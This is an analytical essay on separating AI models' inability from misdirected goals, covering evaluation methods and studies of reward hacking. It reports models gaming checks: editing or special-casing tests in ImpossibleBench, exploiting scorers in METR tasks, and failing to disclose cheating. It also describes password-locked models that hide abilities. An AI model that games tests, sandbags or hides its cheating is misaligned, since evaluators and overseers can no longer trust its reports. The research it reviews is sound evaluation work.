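Later experiments partly address the complaint about crude differences. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained simulated mice to find cheese in mazes where it was usually in the top left corner. They varied the share of training mazes in which going to the corner was the wrong choice. With ordinary training, the mice kept misgeneralising until this share reached about 10%. In mazes where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent the failure. Some exposure to the difference is therefore not always enough to prevent misgeneralisation, though the mazes were still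 small simulated grids.

Rare exceptions may have little effect on training. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce this mouse.

The researchers also tried methods that repeatedly train the mouse on the mazes where its regret seems highest. They proved that an ideal version would prevent the failure if the reward is reliable in the rare mazes. In practice, the method has to estimate the best achievable score in each maze. But one version calculated it exactly, and its strongest form worked at every nonzero share they tested, down to 0.001%.

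Another version used the highest score the agent had reached in that maze. In the task with keys and chests, the agent rarely did well by chance when chests were scarce, so this estimate was too low, and one method that relied on it did worse than ordinary training. If an agent has never done better in a maze than it does now, its estimated regret there is zero, however much better it could do. This is the same mistake as including only the agent's own behaviour in the feasible set.

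Hadshar also questions the word "goal", because experiments so far had shown only how systems behaved, and nobody could say what goal, if any, they had learned. Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the paper with Shah and colleagues, told Hadshar something similar in an interview, "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something." Their definition allows for this, since it requires no internal representation of a goal. Hadshar also suggests that whether a system has learned a goal or a heuristic may not matter if it is sufficiently capable, because it would be misaligned in practice either way. This is a good reply if the concern is harm, but a developer who has to repair the agent still needs to know whether it could have behaved differently.

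Hadshar gives two reasons why the evidence might be weak even if the problem is real. The systems of the time may not have been goal-directed enough to show it clearly, and researchers may need better tools for examining networks from the inside.

A wrong goal can also be hard to distinguish from a lack of ability. Researchers found that an image classifier was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. One can say that it competently pursues the wrong goal, detecting rulers, but it is also bad at detecting tumours. Hadshar argues that developers are unlikely to deploy systems with wrong goals if those goals usually come with such obvious failures.

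The division is no clearer for agents that plan. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that imagine a future situation and then try to bring it about. Most of them accepted imagined targets they could never reach. An observer who sees such an agent pursue an impossible target might conclude that it has the wrong goal, when it may have misjudged how to achieve the right one. Zhao improved the agents' performance by adding a component that learned to estimate which targets were reachable and rejected the rest.

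## How can ability be established apart from the behaviour in question?

To claim that a trained model could have done better, we have to say what "could" means for a fixed set of weights. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt philosophers' long-standing account of human ability, on which someone can swim if they would swim if they tried. In their version, a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at the task when it tries.

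"The model" here means only the weights and the architecture. The prompt, the method of picking words from the model's output probabilities and any surrounding software are background conditions, so a bad prompt doesn't remove a capability, just as bad lighting doesn't remove an expert's ability to spot a forged vase. The word "reliably" rules out luck, since a program that picks every word at random will occasionally answer any question correctly. The capabilities that fit this definition are close to the inducible set, which is everything the finished weights can do with a fixed added input.

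### What counts as trying?

Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They suggest testing whether the output changes when someone alters the question in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when the alteration doesn't matter. A model that is adding should change its answer when 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, but not when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model instructed to answer 57 to every question gets 23 + 34 right but fails the test, because it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34. The evaluator discards answers that fail the test and counts successes among the rest.

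The test doesn't always show which task the model is attempting. Suppose a model's answer is always one more than the sum. Its answers depend on the numbers and not on the wording, so it passes the test for trying to add, which would mean it is unable to add. But it also passes the test for trying to give the sum plus one, which it does every time. We need to know its goal before we can say what it is unable to do. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour never fully determines the best explanation, and say that evaluators may need to look inside the model.

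The corridor agent goes right wherever the coin is, so by this test it isn't trying to reach the coin, and its failures don't count against its ability. That seems correct if the agent can see the coin. But a blind agent would behave the same way, so the test would discard its failures too. In either case, the evaluator has no attempts to count.

Harding and Sharadin also consider a model whose training against hate speech worked so well that no prompt could make it try to produce any. It might still succeed if it tried, but they think we would say that the training had removed the ability. They therefore suggest adding a requirement that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. On this amended account, if no input can change a model's aim, the model is unable to do otherwise, so a wrong goal and an inability can be the same fact about its weights.

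Evaluators can often avoid defining "trying" by looking for successes. If a model reliably does something, and not by coincidence, it can do it.

### Success on matched tasks

The simplest method is to find another task that needs the same skill and see whether the model succeeds there. Suppose a coding model leaves a bug in a long program, and someone says that it could not have recognised the bug. If the model reliably finds the same kind of bug in short programs, it can recognise such bugs, though it may still be unable to do so in long programs. Success on the other task is therefore stronger evidence when that task closely matches the original.

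A model can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Harding and Sharadin describe research on BERT, an older language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and did worse on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer. Models may also pass a test by memorising its answers or by cheating.

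Failures on matched tasks mislead at least as often. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand the question. Similarly, a language model may fail to answer in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong one. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds that extra task demands or limits on computation can push a model's performance below its competence. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), evaluators often take good performance as proof of competence and bad performance as proof that it is missing.

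### Predicting a score from separate skills

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turn matched tasks into a measurement. They test each skill that a larger task needs, predict the score the model would get if it used those skills fully, and compare this with its actual score:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score)

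The random score is what a policy gets by choosing actions at random. The predicted score is the best that any policy with the model's level of skill could get. The policies with that level of skill form a feasible set, and the evidence for this set comes from outside the disputed task.

Suppose the random score is 20, the predicted score is 80 and the actual score is 50. Goal-directedness is then (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.5, so the model achieved half of the improvement over random that its skills made possible. If a perfect score is 100, the model fell 50 points short. Its limited skills account for 20 of those points, and the other 30 are its regret, the gap between its predicted and actual scores. A model can score 1 on this measure without doing the task perfectly. A result above 1 means the researchers underestimated its skills.

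The tasks take place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, which the model controls by writing commands.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, choosing the best |
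| Plan and execute | Choose the arrangement and build it, although some actions go wrong and irrelevant text sometimes appears | The three skills above, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights at the start | All five skills |

The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a random error of typically 10% of the height, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. Averaging four measurements reduces the typical error to 0.4 cm, and averaging 16 reduces it to 0.2 cm. The model can take any number of measurements, so a precise estimate depends more on repeating the measurement than on skill.

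For the information-gathering task, the researchers calculated the predicted score as follows:

1. Ask the model only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors over many runs.
2. Take the true heights from a run of the full task, and add to each an error drawn at random from that record.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest, and note their true combined height.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the results.

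If the blocks are 9, 8 and 7 cm and the measurement errors are −1.5, 0 and +0.8 cm, the estimates are 7.5, 8 and 7.8 cm. The simulated model therefore stacks the second and third blocks and gets 15 cm, although the first two would have given 17 cm. The prediction thus accounts for the mistakes that the model's imprecise measuring would cause.

The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not use their skills fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, and their shortfall on the two tasks that involved measuring was too small for the researchers to be certain of it. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them several times,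 but it built the tower without measuring again, and the result was poor.

A low score did not always mean low goal-directedness. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as their skills allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than the others on the larger task, so their goal-directedness was lower.

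### Do the separate skills combine?

The prediction assumes that a model with all the separate skills can also put them together. If it can't, a lack of ability will look like a failure to use ability. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this. They read the records of the runs and found that the models nearly always had the right plan. On the three tasks that involve choosing an arrangement, though, the prompt had to include a reminder that the first idea might not be the best.

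They also checked whether the models perform worse in long conversations. They took the three Gemini models through the skills one at a time in a single conversation, asking for the height of each block before asking for the tower. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, and often about as well as when they did each part in isolation. The exceptions were mostly from Gemini 1.5 Flash. Conversation length therefore doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

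But the experimenters also decided what the model should do next and let it finish each part before moving on. A model might be able to do every part when asked but unable to keep track of when to do each one. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark about measuring again is evidence against this explanation in one run, since the model had evidently identified the right next step. Comparing performance on the full task with and without a written checklist would test the explanation more generally.

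The prediction can also be too low. Everitt and colleagues measure a model's skill by its errors in the height-estimation task, but they treat the number of measurements it takes in the same task as another sign of goal-directedness. If a model also measures carelessly when estimating heights is its only task, they will underestimate its skill and overestimate how fully it uses that skill. In the worked example, if the model could have reached 95 instead of 80, its goal-directedness would be 30 / 75 = 0.4 instead of 0.5.

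The experiment is good evidence that many of these models could have built better towers, but even a correct prediction would not explain why they didn't. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short or finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block 16 times.

### A measure that leaves ability out

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how well a goal predicts an agent's actions. They model the agent as pursuing the goal with some degree of reliability, choose the degree that best fits its actions, and calculate how much better this model predicts those actions than random guessing does.

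In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model gives each move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual moves is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69.

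The measure covers every score that some policy could reach in the environment, so it allows for agents of any competence. But it doesn't restrict the policies to those within the particular agent's ability. An example with two mice illustrates how it differs from Everitt and colleagues' measure. Both mice reach the cheese 80% of the time. One has a perfect sense of smell but sometimes turns the wrong way, while the other always follows its nose, which is right 80% of the time.

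| Mouse | Best chance of cheese it could have | Everitt and colleagues' measure | MacDermott and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect nose, sometimes turns the wrong way | 1.0 | (0.8 − 0.5) / (1.0 − 0.5) = 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Unreliable nose, always follows it | 0.8 | (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1.0 | 0.19 |

An analyst could model the unreliable nose by treating the smell of the cheese, rather than its position, as what the mouse observes. The mouse that always follows its nose would then get 0.69. So the calculation can account for limits on perception, but only if the analyst already knows about them.

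MacDermott and colleagues' measure also gives 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because the position of the cheese predicts the mouse's movements equally well. This suits their purpose of detecting behaviour that is unlikely to be accidental, but the measure therefore can't show whether an agent could have done better.

### Changing the instructions or incentives

An evaluator can also change the prompt while keeping the weights and the task the same, for example by asking for more care, promising a reward or adding a few solved examples. If the score rises, and the addition contains no help with the task itself, the model had the ability and was not using it.

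Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" on the information-gathering task, and its score went up. When they told it that its answer didn't matter, its score went down. Neither message contained any information about the blocks in the task. The encouraged model still scored far below its predicted score, which could mean that the prediction was too high or that encouragement is a weak incentive for a language model. Because the incentive may be weak, a score that doesn't change with the prompt is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

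A prompt can also supply the ability it seems to reveal. In an extreme case, the prompt contains the answer and the model repeats it. It is harder to tell whether solved examples supply an ability or reveal one. Harding and Sharadin think that solved examples work partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it does try.

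Trying many prompts also creates a statistical problem. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 20 problems, whatever the prompt. If an evaluator tries 100 prompts and the results are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one prompt will produce 15 or more correct answers. The evaluator should test the winning prompt on new problems before concluding that the model can solve three-quarters of them.

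### Does brief further training reveal an ability or teach it?

Prompting and further training are both forms of *elicitation*, the attempt to get the best performance a trained model is capable of. In further training, or fine-tuning, the evaluator trains the model on some examples of the desired behaviour and tests it on new ones. Strictly, this produces a different model, but Harding and Sharadin still count success as indirect evidence about the original if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training.

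The difficulty is that the extra training may have created the ability. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical beforehand, and that further training may improve the score in both cases. They propose to measure how much information the model takes in from the training examples. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, encoding that answer takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of ½ and 4 bits for 1/16. With n training examples,

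excess description length = (total bits for the training answers, each counted before the model trains on it) − n × (average bits for a new answer after training)

Suppose each question has 16 possible answers, and two models both start by guessing and answer perfectly by the end of 1,000 examples. One answers perfectly after two examples, so its excess is 2 × 4 = 8 bits. The other improves steadily, so the number of bits it needs per answer falls from 4 to 0 and averages 2, which makes its excess 2,000 bits. The two models have the same accuracy before and after training, but the first needed far less information from the examples, which suggests that it already had most of the ability.

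A small number of bits doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because some things are easy to learn from scratch. A model could learn the rule "always choose the third answer" from a few examples. The measure is most useful for comparing skills of similar complexity.

Experiments support the idea that models learn things faster when they already partly know them. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained a language model to match medical terms with their identification codes. The strongest predictor of how quickly the model learned a code was whether it already had some knowledge of the code that it couldn't reliably produce. The result also suggests that ability can be a matter of degree.

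*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) adds control behaviours for comparison. The experiments limited the share of trainable parameters that the extra training could change. In the larger models, these parameters were in a small add-on to the network. Changing 5% was enough to make the model Gemma express emotional distress, a hidden behaviour it was already known to have. It took at least 25% to make Gemma answer English questions in Greek or mention birds in almost every sentence. But Gemma can presumably write Greek if asked, so the higher figure doesn't show that it lacked the ability. The method seems to detect how close a behaviour is to the model's existing habits, rather than whether the model is capable of it.

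### Testing elicitation on known abilities

Evaluators rarely know which abilities a model has, so they can't tell how many their methods miss. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training language models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover those abilities without the password.

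Further training generally recovered the hidden abilities, though less reliably without high-quality demonstrations of the task. Training on one hidden ability could also recover others, including some locked behind different passwords. Researchers had hidden these abilities on purpose through additional training, and abilities that have gone unused for other reasons may be harder to recover.

### Evidence from inside the model

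Researchers can also look for an ability in the network's internal activity. In *probing*, they train a simple program to read a fact from that activity, such as which side the coin is on. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) used this method on a model that had learned to write stories with a plot twist. Further training almost completely stopped the model from writing twists. When this training used the lower of two speeds, probes could still identify the type of story about as well as before. Training the model to write twists again then easily restored the behaviour. Recognising a type of story is necessary for writing it but not sufficient, so the probes alone did not show that the model could still write twists.

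Probes can find information that the model can't use. The image from the corridor agent's camera contains the coin's position, and a powerful enough probe could extract it even if the agent's network never learned to. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and compare them with probes on an untrained network.

Intervening on the network gives stronger evidence. Suppose researchers find a number inside the corridor agent's network that is positive when the coin is on the left and negative when it is on the right. They could multiply this number by ten in every run. If the agent then walks to the coin wherever it is, the network must already have detected the coin and been able to act on what it detected. If the agent breaks down, that would not show inability, because the change may have pushed the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Setting the number by hand to match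 the coin's position would show less than multiplying it, because the researchers would be finding the coin for the agent.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines several methods because an agent may fail consistently due to limited ability rather than the lack of a goal. It starts with standard capability tests, then changes the environment, and then probes for information about the goal before and after the agent reasons. The agent's behaviour was stable when the changes kept the task equally difficult, but harder tasks and irrelevant cues that resembled goals both affected it. The effect of difficulty points to limited ability, but the effect of the cues is harder to explain that way.

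### Why is inability harder to prove?

A genuine success puts a lower bound on what a model can do. Suppose a model scores 50 on a task, and a fixed addition to the prompt raises its score on new problems to 65. Its regret relative to the inducible set is then at least 15, and it could be more, because another prompt might raise the score to 90. The result refutes the excuse that the model could do no better than 50. If a hundred prompts had failed to raise the score, the excuse would still be unproven, because an untried prompt might work.

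Proofs that a system can't do something usually rely on how the system works. For example, a corridor agent that can't see the coin provably scores at most 0.5 when both ends are equally likely. A language model without access to outside information can't reliably report the result of a coin toss that happened after its training. These arguments apply to every policy, including those nobody has tried. For most skills of a large language model, such as finding a subtle bug, no comparable argument is available.

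Failure to elicit an ability is evidence that the model lacks it, and this evidence is stronger when the method more reliably finds abilities that exist. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it, and that the method never creates abilities. If the method brings out existing abilities 95% of the time, a failure lowers the chance that the model has this one from 50% to about 5%. If it works only 60% of the time, the chance falls to about 29%. Experiments such as Greenblatt and colleagues' can help estimate these rates, but they also suggest that the rate is lower when good demonstrations are missing. This may happen when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating the task, so evaluators should be especially slow to conclude that a model can't do something that people can't do either.

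## Does a model that cheats on a task lack the ability to solve it?

When a language model cheats on a coding task, the run gives no direct evidence of whether the model could have solved the task, because it may never have used the skill in question. To measure ability from such runs, a tester has to decide what the model would have done if it had kept to the rules.

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, faced this decision with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR summarises a model's ability as a *50% time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that this is different from how long the model runs. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's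 *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
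|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

### What each rule assumes

Suppose a model attempts one task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly twice and cheats five times. Let x be the chance that it would have solved the task honestly in the runs where it cheated. Its honest success rate would then have been

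(3 + 5x) / 10

Counting the cheating runs as failures gives 30%, which is correct if x is 0. Counting them as successes gives 80%, which is correct if x is 1. Discarding them leaves three successes in five runs, or 60%, which is correct if x is 0.6, meaning the model would have done as well in the discarded runs as it did in the others. The 60% figure is too high if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, and too low if it cheats mainly because the shortcut is quicker, in runs that were already going well.

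The three rules therefore correspond to different feasible sets. Let U be 1 for an honest solution and 0 for anything else. A cheating run then has a regret of 0 if the model could not have solved the task honestly, and 1 if it certainly could have.

METR's usual rule requires no assumption about x if the time horizon only describes what the model did within the rules. Reading 11.3 hours as the limit of what the model can do does require one. Counting cheating as success also requires no assumption if the tester accepts any method that gets a high score, but then the result doesn't measure the ability to solve the tasks as intended.

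The effect on the time horizon is especially large if cheating is concentrated in the long tasks. In this invented example, a model attempts each of three tasks ten times.

| Time a person needs | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating runs | Success rate if cheating fails | If discarded | If cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 89% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 71% | 80% |
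| 16 hours | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The success rate falls to 50% at a task length of 4 hours under the first rule and 16 hours under the second, though the 16-hour figure depends on only two honest runs. Under the third rule, the rate never falls to 50%, so the time horizon is longer than the longest task.

In METR's real data, discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, including the 11.3 hours from its usual rule. That figure depends on detecting the cheating, since a missed case counts as an honest success. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

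METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This evidence has the advantage of not depending on the disputed runs, but a single model could be an exception to the trend, and the scores came from the model's developer.

### Tasks that no honest program can pass

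*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed the uncertainty about x by making honest success impossible. It used existing coding tasks from LiveCodeBench, which contains short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which contains repairs to large, real programs. Each task has a written description and a set of automatic tests. The researchers used a language model to change the tests so that they contradicted the description.

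Suppose the description implies that a function should return 4 when its input is 2. In the "one-off" version, one test is changed to require 5. In the "conflicting" version, the original test stays and a second test requires 5. The researchers checked each altered SWE-bench task by running the known correct repair and an empty repair, and removed the task if either one passed. This left 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 from LiveCodeBench, each in both versions.

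The models were instructed to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a flawed test. A model that passed had therefore broken its instructions. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the answer needed to pass it. The table shows how often GPT-5, the most capable model in the study, cheated under different conditions.

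| Tasks | Version | Instructions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | One-off | Strict | 76% |
| SWE-bench | Conflicting | Strict | 54% |
| SWE-bench | Conflicting | Looser | 66% |
| SWE-bench | Conflicting | Strict, with a command that ends the run | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench | One-off | Strict | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Conflicting | Strict | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench | Conflicting | Looser | 92% |

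The last two rows are good evidence that GPT-5 could have refrained from cheating. They differ only in the fixed instructions, so the policy that cheats in 1% of runs is in the model's inducible set. If U is the share of runs without cheating, the policy under the looser instructions has a regret of at least 0.91. The change in instructions made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original, solvable problems, so the stricter instructions apparently didn't reduce cheating by making the model a better programmer.

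The command that ends the run also reduced cheating by another OpenAI model, o3, from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Without the command, the software returned the results of failed tests, and the model was supposed to continue. The model could still have submitted correct code and let it fail, but it had no simple way to stop.

A model that passes the one-off version may sometimes be confused about which requirement is right. Zhong and colleagues describe a repair in which Claude Opus 4.1 followed the wrong test and said this would keep older programs working. They could not tell whether it had invented the excuse or misunderstood the task. Confusion is a less plausible explanation in the conflicting version, because no ordinary function can return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

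ImpossibleBench can't show whether a model that cheats on a solvable task could have solved it. No model can pass its impossible tasks honestly, so a model that cheats on 76% of them might never cheat on solvable tasks, or might cheat on many that it could have solved. The original version of each task gives some evidence of skill. A model that solves it honestly can write the code that the description asks for, and could submit the same code in the impossible version. But some passes on the original tasks may also involve cheating. The researchers read some of the passes that an automatic monitor had flagged and found that most were attempts to cheat.

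On SWE-bench, models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks than on those of harder ones. This suggests that models don't cheat only because they lack ability, but the evidence is inconclusive because cheating in a large program also takes skill. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting version from 33% to 38%, which is consistent with some cheating following failed attempts.

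A tester could estimate x for a solvable task by blocking the shortcut and running the task again. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but performance on the original tasks also fell. The lost passes may have included both cheating and honest solutions that relied on information in the tests. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored their legitimate performance but prevented only one kind of cheating.

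A low cheating rate can also reflect a lack of ability. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning that trained them to reason. The later model in each pair exploited flaws in its tasks 32% to 170% more often. But the earlier models had more trouble with the complicated tasks and sometimes couldn't get far enough to cheat. Part of the increase may therefore come from greater skill rather than a greater tendency to cheat.

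### Do models recognise that they are cheating?

A model might cheat because it misunderstood what the user wanted. This was plausible for the agent steering the boat in CoastRunners, which had no general knowledge of how people meant the game to work, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) notes. Language models know much more about what people want, so METR asked o3 about its own behaviour.

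METR found that o3 tried to exploit the scoring in 39 of 128 runs on AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on mostly software tasks. One possible reason is that o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. After o3 produced a plan to copy the scorer's answer instead of computing its own, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. In ten trials, o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its exploit was what the user intended, so it may have misunderstood those tasks.

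The ten answers show that o3 could recognise this plan as unintended when asked, but not that it had done so while making the plan, since the question may have drawn its attention to the problem. A useful control would be to ask the same question about honest plans. If o3 also said "no" to those, its answers would be poor evidence of recognition.

Telling the model beforehand what the user wants is a better test. METR added different sentences to the prompt for a task that scored how fast a script ran. It ran each prompt 20 times and recorded how often o3's first response contained a plan to exploit the scoring.

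| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to exploit the scoring |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because medical researchers will use the script | 70% |

With 20 runs per prompt, 80% and 70% differ by only two runs, so the additions had no clear effect. Forgetting can't easily explain the result, because the plans appeared in the first response. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* also found that o3 often exploited its tasks despite instructions not to, although small changes in wording affected how the models in that study behaved.

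METR suggests another explanation, that models may treat the tasks as a game where unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. If so, o3 could understand an instruction not to cheat but not see its own plan as cheating. The answers o3 gave to the later question are evidence against this for at least one plan.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared six models at low and high reasoning effort. All six exploited their tasks more often at high effort, though the error bars overlapped for three. If models cheated mainly because they thought too little, we would expect them to cheat less at high effort.

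The evidence makes it less plausible that o3 misunderstood the task, at least for some of its exploits, but it doesn't show that o3 could have made the script fast without cheating. A student who copies an answer may know that copying is forbidden and still be unable to solve the problem, but the student could hand in an incomplete answer instead. Similarly, o3 could have submitted a slower script or reported that it had not succeeded. If the designers prefer that to a false result, o3 could have done better even if it was unable to do the task.

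### Does consistent failure mean a wrong goal?

Repeated runs give another kind of evidence, since a model may fail in the same way every time or in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into a consistent part and a varying part:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and *variance* measures how much its results differ from run to run. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if all the error is consistent and 1 if all of it varies.

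For coding tasks, they score each test 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and use the squared difference between the model's score and the target of 1. If a model passes a single test with probability p, its average score is p, so the bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p.

| Chance of passing | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
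| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

For a single test, error-incoherence equals the chance of passing. A model can therefore become more "incoherent" by this measure while making fewer mistakes.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, SWE-bench, and safety questions. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter runs on the same question. The longer runs still had higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar.

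*The Hot Mess of AI* concludes that when advanced systems fail on complex tasks, they are likely to fail inconsistently rather than by pursuing a stable goal. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the pattern found when comparing responses to the same question may come from the questions rather than the models, because a short argument may support only a few of the possible answers, while a longer one can make more of them seem plausible.

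Larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest ones, it stayed level or rose, but the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that steps repeatedly towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers took this to mean the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps reliably.

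In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of propensity, and that the smaller models in this experiment clearly lacked ability. The objection is correct, and it also applies to the first row of the table. A model that never passes a test may be unable to write the code, may always pursue another goal, or may always refuse the task. All three give a bias² of 1 and a variance of 0. In reply to a related criticism, Sohl-Dickstein, the "Hot Mess" paper's senior author, says that a model which schemes against its users would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome they don't want. That is true, but a consistent limit on the model's ability would also show up as bias.

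Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into the average deviation of the model's behaviour from the training objective and the deviation of the training objective from the intended one. The second corresponds to reward misspecification, which they believe played no meaningful role in their tasks. The first covers both goal misgeneralisation and capability failure, so the division doesn't separate these two diagnoses, which are the hardest to distinguish.

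Results that vary between runs can be more informative about ability. If a model solves the task honestly in one run, and not by a lucky guess, then it can do the task, even if it cheats in the other runs.

METR had no such evidence for the tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in every run. Dividing error into bias and variance would not help there, because a run that passes every test by cheating has zero error if the target is passing the tests.

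### What have later tests found?

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI had tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably disclose it. Testers therefore can't rely on models to identify the runs that need separate treatment, even if a model answers correctly when asked about a particular exploit.

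Telling agents not to cheat has not solved the problem either. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a case from the study in which an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole even though the programmer had told it not to cheat or use workarounds.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 0%. On the difficult tasks, a more capable model may have less need to cheat. Greater skill can't explain an improvement on the impossible tasks, so reporting the two groups separately would show how much of the change is due to a weaker tendency to cheat.

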